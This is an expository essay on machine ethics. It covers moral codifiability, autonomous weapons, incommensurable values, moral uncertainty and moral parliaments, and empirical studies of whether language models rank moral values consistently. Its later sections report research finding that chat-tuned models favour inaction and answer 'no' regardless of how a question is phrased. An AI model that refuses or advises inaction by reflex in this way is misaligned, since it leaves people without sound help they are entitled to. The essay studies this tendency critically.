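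Guarini then examined the 24 numbers that represent each case in the network. By his measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's final verdict was "impermissible". He had never told the network which cases were alike. He also replaced the word for killing with one the network had not seen in training, and the verdict changed to "permissible". When he entered killing alone, the verdict was "impermissible".

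Guarini concludes that killing counts against an action throughout the network and escaping a burden counts in favour, but that the last stage of processing gives killing more weight. The network therefore seems to have learned contributory standards without anyone stating them. This is evidence against the idea that the network treats killing to escape a burden as an indivisible whole, although that idea is more extreme than Dancy's view.

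The result is better evidence about the network than about morality. Guarini supplied the cases and the verdicts, and if the verdicts followed simple standards, a successful network would probably learn those standards. A better test of Dancy's view would include many cases like the torturer's pleasure, in which a feature that usually counts in favour of an act counts against it, or vice versa.

### A program need not contain a moral code

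Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use McDowell's conclusion against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post on their paper, sets out the argument like this:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
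2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So the weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues mostly defend the second premise. They point out that even philosophers who believe in principles, such as Mill and Ross, think applying them takes judgement. Olson's Kantian program has this difficulty because somebody has to choose how to describe the maxim.

The first premise is weaker. The blog post replies that a programmer can have a machine work out its own principles from a large set of cases instead of giving it a list. This reply has become much stronger since 2015, because language models have learned to do many things that nobody could write rules for, such as following a conversation.

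The argument depends on an ambiguity in "codifiable". The word can mean that moral judgement can be stated as principles people can read and apply, or only that some computer program, however long and unreadable, would give the same answers. McDowell argues that moral judgement is not codifiable in the first sense. To show that no machine could judge well, Purves and colleagues would also have to rule out the unreadable program, which McDowell's argument does not do.

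McDowell's description of moral learning is closer to machine learning than to ordinary programming. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some of the reasons, and can then go on to new cases. McDowell thinks this would be just as remarkable if the pupil had guessed a universal formula from so little teaching. But he explains the pupil's success by human nature and a common way of life, which a machine shares at most indirectly, through what people have written.

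So McDowell's argument remains an objection to relying on written standards alone. If he is right, a hospital that publishes a set of weights or a scoring scale should expect cases in which following it would be wrong, and will need someone who can recognise them. This applies as much to a language model that scores options on a written scale as to JEREMY.

His discussion of the pupil also gives a reason to be careful about trusting a machine because of its good record. Raters found most of Delphi's answers plausible, yet Delphi approved of genocide if it created jobs. That is a moral version of continuing the series with 1004. People would be astonished if a colleague with a good record said the same thing, because they assume she shares their sense of which cases are alike. A language model may pick up much of this sense from human writing. Researchers can test how much, but any test covers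 a finite number of cases, which is one reason some critics think ethics benchmarks are impossible.

### What the data cannot settle

In a paper for IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025), the philosopher Luca Rivelli argues that a machine cannot learn ethics from data alone. Developers might turn to data if nobody can write the standard down, but Rivelli thinks people always have to make moral choices for the machine, whether or not they notice. He gives three reasons and thinks each is enough on its own.

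One argument rests on David Hume's point that facts about what people do or believe do not establish what they ought to do. A self-driving car that learns from aggressive drivers will learn to put speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Training on works of moral philosophy does not solve the problem, because those works contradict one another. To get a coherent ethics from them, someone has to choose which to include or tell the machine which theory to prefer.

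Rivelli's next reason comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is better than any other on average across every possible problem. Suppose ethicists have judged every combination of the 20 features except one. Their verdicts are logically consistent with the last combination being either permissible or impermissible. A program can make a reasonable guess only if it assumes something about the pattern, such as that similar cases usually get similar verdicts. It cannot learn this assumption from the data, because it needs the assumption to learn anything from the data.

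MedEthEx, for example, needed a built-in preference to settle the two cases that its training left open. Rivelli's own example is a hospital program that estimates how likely each patient is to be in danger. If the developers set it to raise an alarm only at a probability of 0.8 or more, the hospital will waste less money on false alarms but miss more patients who are getting worse. By choosing that number, which looks technical, the developers decide how much money the hospital will spend to avoid missing a patient.

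Rivelli's last reason is that someone has to fit abstract principles to particular situations, which involves the people affected and their own moral claims. He admits that this is the weakest of his three reasons, because machines that keep learning from the world might overcome part of the difficulty.

The first two reasons are convincing, but they count only against a machine that learns ethics with no moral guidance from people, and few researchers have tried to build one. Delphi's developers, for example, chose their crowdworkers and later added Gert's rules. People, too, need assumptions to learn from examples, so the theorems do not show that a machine must judge worse than a person. Rivelli does not reject learning from data, but he wants developers to state and justify the moral assumptions they build in, and people to keep the final authority.

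### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a machine that judged every case correctly would not satisfy Purves and colleagues. Their other argument grants that autonomous weapons might one day make decisions as good as a soldier's:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires taking some fact to be a reason, for example by believing that it counts in favour of the action.
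3. A machine cannot have attitudes of this kind.
4. So a machine cannot decide to kill for the right reasons, which counts against using it even if it chooses its targets well.

To support the first premise, they draw on a long tradition that requires right intention in war. They also imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets, but most people would still think there is something wrong with what he does. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons at all. They think a government should not adopt a policy of deploying many such soldiers, and that autonomous weapons would be similar.

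The racist is a poor model for a machine, though, because he acts for a bad reason and the machine, on their view, acts for none. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues from this difference that it is better to use a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons than soldiers who are likely, but not guaranteed, to act for the right ones. The sociopath is a closer comparison, and the unease about him may come partly from a fear that he will stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching.

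The third premise is harder to assess now than it was in 2015. Purves and colleagues had in mind weapons with narrow abilities, which could not pass for a person in conversation. A language model can generate an explanation that cites the patient's autonomy as the reason for accepting his refusal. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the model has the attitude they require, but it does not show that the model has it, since the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

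They accept that their objection could be outweighed if the weapons were much better than soldiers in other respects, such as making fewer mistakes about who is a combatant. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In 100 decisions, the machine would pick 15 fewer wrong targets. The soldier's better reasons do not seem worth that many lives.

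### When the machine only evaluates

Whether a verdict is right and whether giving it is a moral act are separate questions. A doctor who accepts the patient's refusal because she wants to get home for dinner has made the right decision, if the ethicists are correct, but she deserves no credit. McDowell would agree that she deserves none, since in his view someone who helps others only to gain a good reputation is not showing kindness, even when the help is what the situation requires.

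An automated evaluator gives its verdict to a doctor, who decides whether to treat the patient and can act for the right reasons even if the program has none. The argument from right reasons therefore gives no grounds for thinking that the program's verdict is wrong. The argument does apply if the hospital lets the verdict take effect automatically, because then nobody who could act for a moral reason has made the decision.

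The program must still respond to the right features, such as the patient's understanding, and not just to the mention of his religion. MedEthEx does this within its narrow dilemma, although nobody thinks it cares about patients.

McDowell would question whether seeing what is right can be separated so easily from caring about it. He holds that someone who is not moved to act as a good person would does not fully see the situation as she does. If so, a machine that cares about nothing might miss features that a caring nurse would notice, and would eventually reach wrong verdicts as a result. Psychopaths offer some evidence, but it is disputed. Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but acknowledge that the data also fit the view that they recognise moral facts and are not moved by them. If that second view is correct, a judge can see what is right without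 caring about it. McDowell also explains ordinary failures by desires that cloud a person's view, such as a wish to escape danger, and a program may have no such desires.

The form of the program's answer also affects the doctor's reasons. If the output is only a score of 0.8 for accepting the refusal and 0.6 for trying again, she can have little reason to accept it except that the program is usually right. If the output also includes the grounds for those scores, she can check the grounds and accept the refusal because of them.

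## Whether moral considerations fit on one scale

A program that gives 0.8 to accepting the patient's refusal and 0.6 to trying again treats the two options as points on a line. This makes sense only if the ordering of the options is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are exactly equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C. A finite list of options that meets both conditions can always be numbered so that better options get higher numbers. If either condition fails, no numbering works. For example, if A is worse than B, B is worse than C and C is worse than A, then A's number would have to be lower than itself.

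A score that adds up several considerations also needs comparable units. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One scores 3 for urgency and has waited 1 year, and the other scores 1 and has waited 2 years. Adding gives 4 to 3 in favour of the first patient. If the hospital counts waiting time in months instead, the totals are 15 to 25 in favour of the second. The sum is meaningful only if the hospital has decided how much urgency a month of waiting is worth. MedEthEx doesn't need such a conversion, because its rule compares options duty by duty. No fixed weights reproduce the verdicts it was trained on, but it still returns a better option in each case.

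### Neither better, worse nor equal

The best-known argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

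The same thing can happen with kidneys. Suppose patient A has waited years longer, patient B is in more urgent need, and a committee thinks that neither has the stronger claim. Let A+ be patient A with one more week of waiting. The argument is then:

1. A's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than B's.
2. A+'s claim is stronger than A's.
3. A+'s claim is not stronger than B's.
4. If A's and B's claims were equal, anything stronger than A's would also be stronger than B's.
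5. So A's and B's claims are not equal.

The third step is the one to examine. If A and B were identical, an extra week might well decide between them. Few people would think it does here, because the committee's difficulty was not that the two claims were equal.

Researchers who collect moral judgements usually miss this difference. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg let participants toss a coin between two patients, but a participant may do so because the claims seem equal or because neither equality nor a ranking seems right. To find out which, the researchers would have to add a week to one patient's wait and ask again. Most data for training AI systems contain even less information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers for this purpose generally have to choose one and cannot report that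 the two are incomparable.

Some philosophers reply that A and B do have an order and the committee doesn't know it. If so, a single score could be correct even where thoughtful people are stuck. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, doubt that ignorance is the problem, because studying the options further or asking experts does not seem to help. One of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needed him. Even if he had known exactly how both choices would turn out, he might still have found neither better.

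### Three explanations

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true. He thinks some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that people who would put companionship and money on one scale are not capable of that kind of companionship, not that companionship is worth more. If he is right, it is a mistake for a program to score both, even if its arithmetic is correct.

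Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable, but in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, that she calls being "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they are too different to be exactly equal. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so, working back up the series, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. But the same style of reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains one removes, which is a reason to be wary of it.

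John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that the whole phenomenon is vagueness. Some shades of purple are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not redder, because "redder" has borderline cases, and "better" may have them too. Broome once relied on a principle that ruled out anything except vagueness. Roughly, the principle is that if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. He now accepts that it has counterexamples and treats it as evidence rather than proof.

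An illustration shows how vagueness could produce the kidney committee's reaction. Give A 6 for waiting and 4 for urgency, A+ 6.2 and 4, and B 4 and 6. Suppose that any weight on waiting from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest on urgency:

| Weight on waiting | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.80 | 4.88 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 5.20 | 5.32 | 4.80 |

A+ beats A in every row, but neither of them beats B in every row. Each row ranks all three options, and on Broome's view it is vague which row is right. Raz could accept the same table and add that no row is right, so the table cannot settle their dispute. The practical danger is that a program that uses only the middle row will report that A+ should get the kidney, without showing that a slightly different weight would have given it to B.

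### Returning several options

A program can avoid this by returning every option that is undominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every consideration and better on one. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that took a similar approach to allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the longer journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, differences between regions and transport distances, among other results. They could then discard every policy that did worse than another on all measures, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

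This works well with hundreds of policies but badly with two options. In the antibiotic case, trying again is better on harm and benefit, while accepting is better on autonomy. Neither option dominates the other, so the program would return both and the doctor would learn nothing new.

Wang also objects that an undominated set doesn't distinguish between pairs of options that are equal, incommensurable or clearly ordered. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both options are undominated, because only the second provides cake. A program could rule out the cake option by testing a range of weights, as in the kidney table, and dropping any option that another beats throughout the range. But someone has to choose the range, and a range wide enough to satisfy everyone may rule out very few options.

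Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, give the example of a care robot bringing medicine to a patient who refuses it. Their program first returns two solutions, one that withholds the medicine out of respect for the patient's autonomy and one that gives it for the patient's good. It then assigns a 9 to withholding, because the patient is very reluctant, and a 7 to giving, because the risk of harm is fairly high. It therefore slightly recommends withholding, though a person can overrule it. Baldi and colleagues deliberately put weights only on the facts, not on the ethical principles. But comparing the 9 with the 7 still assumes that reluctance and risk have a common unit, which returning two separate solutions did not require.

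Allowing any option that is not worse than the others can also lead to a worse result over time. Suppose a hospital uses a policy that favours urgent patients. A slightly wasteful policy that favours those who have waited longest is not worse, so the program permits a switch. The following year it permits a switch back to an even more wasteful version of the urgency policy. Each step was permissible, but the hospital now has a worse version of its original policy. Broome answers that choosing one option over another also commits you against worse versions of the one you rejected, unless you disown the earlier choice. A program could follow this advice only if it kept a record of past decisions.

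Risk adds a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare described. Suppose A and B are on a par, and a fair coin will decide what each of two actions brings:

| Action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, slightly improved | B, slightly improved |
| Second | B | A |

The first action seems better, since each of its possible results improves on one that the second action offers with the same probability. Yet however the coin lands, the two actions' results are only on a par. Hare would choose the first action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little agreement, so the designer of a program that allows parity has to decide whether it should choose as Hare would.

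### Unsure which theory is right

People can also be unsure which moral theory to use. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Kira, who is ordering dinner and divides her confidence among four views. Three are utilitarian and permit only the best option, but they disagree about which animals count:

| Dish | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
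|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |

If Kira follows the most likely theory, she orders the pork pie. That method depends on how she counts theories. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but splits this equally among ten versions, at 9 per cent each, would have to follow a rival theory at 10 per cent. If Kira picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Both methods ignore the stakes. On the first view, the wrong dish gives Kira a little less pleasure, while on some of the others it means the slaughter of an animal that matters morally.

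MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method that includes the stakes, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each theory scores each option by how strongly it supports it, and the chooser multiplies every score by their credence, or degree of confidence, in that theory:

expected choiceworthiness = sum over theories of (credence × score)

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts autonomy first and 0.4 in one that puts welfare first:

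| Option | Autonomy first (0.6) | Welfare first (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Try again | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Accepting wins by 6 to 4. Doubling the second theory's units raises the score for trying again to 20, so trying again wins by 8 to 6, even though the theory's claims about the patient haven't changed. The verdict changes once one of the second theory's units is worth more than 1.5 of the first theory's, and neither theory contains an exchange rate.

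One remedy is to give the theories equal influence by setting each one's worst option to 0 and its best to 10, as the table already does. But then the result depends too much on which options are listed. Suppose we add the option of forcing the drug on the patient, and the autonomy theory puts this as far below trying again as trying again is below accepting. Rescaled, the autonomy theory gives accepting 10, trying again 5 and forcing 0. If the welfare theory gives forcing 5, the totals are 6 for accepting, 7 for trying again and 2 for forcing. Trying again now wins because the list includes an option that neither theory recommends.

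A theory can also dominate the result if its scores are extreme, a problem known as fanaticism. If the doctor has a credence of only 0.01 in a theory that gives trying again a score of 1,000, that theory adds 10 points, more than enough to reverse the 6 to 4 verdict. Newberry and Ord mention a related problem with theories like Raz's, on which many options are incomparable. Such a theory has no number to add to the sum, so on one interpretation even a tiny credence in it makes every option incomparable.

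### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that conflicts between moral theories could be settled by bargaining instead. In his moral parliament, which he developed with Toby Ord, each theory has delegates in proportion to the chooser's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. They add a deception that a real parliament could not sustain, in which the delegates believe the lottery will decide but the option with the most votes wins. This prevents a fringe option from winning by luck.

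The doctor's parliament would have 60 delegates for autonomy and 40 for welfare. If they make no deal, each side votes for its favourite. The autonomy delegates can then expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 from the lottery by their own theory's scores, and the welfare delegates 0.4 × 10 = 4 by theirs. Suppose someone proposes that a member of the patient's own faith be asked to talk with him, which the autonomy theory scores at 6.5 and the welfare theory at 4.5. Both groups prefer this to the lottery, so all 100 delegates can vote for it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would rule out this compromise, because it totals 5.7, against 6 for accepting. If the welfare theory's units are doubled, the compromise totals 7.5, against 8 for trying again. The delegates would make the same deal with either set of units, because they never compare one theory's scores with another's.

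A parliament that votes on one pair of options at a time can violate transitivity. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament has no overall ranking. As a result, a series of its decisions can be worse by every theory's standard than another series would have been. Making all of life's decisions at once would solve this, but nobody could do it. Newberry and Ord think avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily means accepting intransitivity.

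Some decisions allow an easier compromise. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theory that recommends each one. A hospital could divide a budget this way, but it has to give a donated kidney to a single patient.

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a version for language models, with delegates representing duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question, which every other delegate can then revise. Finally, each delegate scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Revision replaces bargaining, but the last step is expected choiceworthiness again. The cap of 1 prevents fanaticism, since a theory with a credence of 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to an answer's total.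 It does so by limiting how much worse a theory can rate a murder than a fib.

One of their scored examples is close to the antibiotic case. The answer being scored is that refusing life-saving treatment for religious reasons is acceptable because "patient autonomy is paramount". The people who prepared the data gave this answer 0.6 for duty, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.6 for virtue, which averages 0.4 with equal credences. The 0 is debatable, since many utilitarians think people usually fare better when they control their own treatment.

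Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step. They had three chatbots from 2023 score 20 answers and added up the squared differences from human scores. The totals ranged from 4.60 to 12.23 when the chatbots gave a single score, and from 2.98 to 3.78 when they gave a separate score for each theory. But the chatbots that gave separate scores had also seen 40 examples, while the others had seen none. Also, even a good judge cannot match three different targets with a single number. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a parliament judges better.

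### Do language models have a ranking?

A language model will readily give scores, but its choices may not fit any ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of kinds, they asked a model which situation was morally worse and had it reply with "1" or "2". They repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models.

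They did not count answers. Before a model prints a word or number, it assigns a probability to each possibility, and the researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". They then checked each set against three models of transitive choice:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the language model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair.
- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 0.9.
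- The general random utility model allows several rankings, as if the language model drew one at random for each choice.

The third is not just a looser version of the first. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, each with a probability of 0.6, no single ranking fits, but a mixture of rankings does. The number of sets out of 12 that passed each test was:

| Language model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
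|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 is a stronger result than it looks, because a program that chose at random would almost never pass. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice among seven things, or 0.24 per cent, are transitive. The models' choices clearly have some order, but mostly a weak one.

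The rankings are also unstable. Wasson and colleagues compared the two presentation orders for each model at each level of severity. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or where transitivity failed. Some changes were trivial, such as two neighbours trading positions, but others were larger. At the fourth level, Grok first ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven, and a man who cancels a blind date when he sees his date as the second least bad. When the order was reversed, the two swapped places.

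Averaging each model's 12 sets, as Wasson and colleagues did, hides this. On average, all the models except Llama had an orderly ranking that passed both the weak utility and random utility tests, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. According to the paper, these average rankings match none of the individual sets. Its detailed results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2 produced its average ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

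Averaging a model's judgments over both orders of presentation can make inconsistent choices look consistent. If a model always judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, and makes the opposite choices when the options in each pair are swapped, neither set of choices is transitive. Yet the average probability for every pair is 0.5, which passes both tests. Averaging is also a standard way to cancel a tendency to favour whichever option comes first, so an average ranking may partly reflect something real. However, a nurse who asks once, in one order, may get an answer that doesn't match that ranking.

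The agreement about physical harm and loyalty may also have arisen because the models responded to how bad each act was rather than to what kind of wrong it was. People had rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts at every level. This does not affect the transitivity results, which depend only on whether the choices are consistent with each other.

The main limit is that Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read each answer from its first token, the first piece of text a model produces. Models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions. The study also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, for which token probabilities are not available. Because the models had to choose, the test could not detect incommensurability. Someone who finds both A and A+ incommensurable with B, but has to pick, might pick A over B and B over A+. They would obviously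 also prefer A+ to A, so their choices would form a circle even though their values may be sensible.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test that avoids much of this difficulty and includes reasoning. They took 100 statements describing outcomes, not all of them moral, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. GPT-5.4 models then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. Someone who finds two options incommensurable may pick either, but has no reason to pick one less often after it improves. Ajayi and colleagues therefore counted how often the model's preference for a statement never fell as the statement got better:

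| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and it helped more than size did, since the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The standard is strict, because a single dip from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues had discarded any statement if another model could not put its seven versions in the intended order, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

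## Whether automation removes bias

Unlike the surgeon who had to allocate a kidney at 3 a.m., a program does not get tired or have favourites. It can count everyone equally, and a person's name cannot directly affect its verdict if nobody enters it. Researchers can also test a program more thoroughly than a doctor. They can give it the same case a thousand times with one word changed, whereas a doctor would remember the case and try to be consistent. When a test reveals a bias, the developer can correct every copy of the program at once.

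A little-noticed post on an online forum goes much further. Its author defines ethics as the hypothetical point where "bias has been removed from moral systems", and imagines an AI that measures how much good and harm each person has done and rewards or punishes them in proportion. The author counts people's beliefs and intentions among the biases to remove. On this view, killing someone by accident is as wrong as killing them on purpose if the results are the same.

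A commenter objected that ethics is about welfare, and that punishing anyone would only add suffering, because punishment can't change the past and a powerful enough AI would have better ways to prevent future harm. The author replied that the purpose is to measure what people have done, whatever effect this has on their behaviour. The two disagree about what morality requires, and removing bias can't settle that, because they would first have to agree on what counts as a bias. The post describes positive value roughly as improvement in quality of life multiplied by scale and time, but gives no procedure for testing whether a verdict is free of bias.

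The word "bias" covers two faults. A program is biased in operation when irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, change its verdict. It is biased in design when its standard counts the wrong things or gives them the wrong weight, even if it applies that standard identically to everyone. Researchers can find bias in operation by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes, but they need a moral argument to show bias in design.

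### How consistent are human experts?

A program could show some bias and still be an improvement on people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. They then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

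One case in the study was the trolley problem, in which a switch diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path. Of the respondents who saw the switch first, 24 per cent rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the push first. The order affected philosophers, including those who specialised in ethics, no less than other respondents.

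Wording had an even larger effect. Respondents read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. One programme would save 200 of the 800 for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 79 per cent when they were described as deaths. Among other respondents, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Some respondents had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect.

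One possible defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the certain option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because the wording had less effect when respondents had just seen a similar case with the opposite wording. If the effect came from a difference in meaning, it should have persisted.

Experts may be less affected by framing than laypeople in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. By their stricter standard, one kind clearly affected philosophers and two clearly affected laypeople, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann think nobody can predict where expertise will help without testing.

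These results also matter for programs that learn from ethicists, as MedEthEx did. If the ethicists had judged the training cases in another order, the program might have learned a different rule.

### What changes a language model's verdict

JEREMY is more consistent than the philosophers in this respect, because the order of addition doesn't affect a sum. By contrast, many details of the description given to a language model can affect its answers.

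Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on the same moral dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the first of the study's four experiments used 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias.

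404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports the size of the effect in questions about helping others, such as whether to keep a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the option that helped others about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none.

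The models preferred inaction even when acting would not break a moral rule, so respect for such rules does not fully explain the preference. Still, not everyone will agree that it is a bias. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and a cautious adviser might reasonably lean towards leaving things as they are.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, which is harder to defend. If your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call?" has given opposite advice about the same choice. 404 Media reports that in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

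Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both tendencies strongly. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. The evidence comes from one family of models, but the explanation is plausible. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers one at a time may find a cautious "no" sensible without seeing that the model also answers "no" to the reversed question.

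*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* covers more kinds of change. The researchers collected 2,939 personal conflicts that people had posted on Reddit in early 2025. They had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways and four others decide who was at fault. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather. Changes of viewpoint retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's own vocabulary. The researchers also left some posts alone and changed only the instructions, by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the same instructions into a separate message that sets up the task. The table shows how often the verdict changed:

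| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No change, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

The last column gives the share of posts on which a model's verdict varied across three identical runs. The researchers conclude that surface edits matter little, because the 7.5 per cent rate for those edits is within this range of random variation. But a difference is more likely to appear among three runs than between one new run and the majority verdict of the earlier three. If a model's verdict varies between two options, a new identical run would differ from that majority at one third to two thirds of the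 rate in the last column, or about 3 to 6 per cent of the time. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect beyond random variation.

The effect of viewpoint is much too large to be random, but some of it may not be bias, because telling a story in the third person can make someone's intentions seem less clear. Moving the same instructions to another message is a cleaner test because it leaves the story unchanged, and doing so changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

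In a larger test of 1,200 stories, some of them rewritten, verdicts under different structured instructions agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. Agreement is probably higher for ordinary posts, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including those that change most easily.

The models also blamed the narrator much less when nobody asked them for a verdict. With the usual instructions, they put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. When they received only the story, that share fell to 9.2 per cent, and in 21 per cent of cases they assigned no blame. The exact figures are uncertain, because another model sorted these free replies into verdicts and human checkers agreed with each other on only about two thirds of them. Even so, someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may get a milder judgement than the same model gives in tests that ask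 for a verdict.

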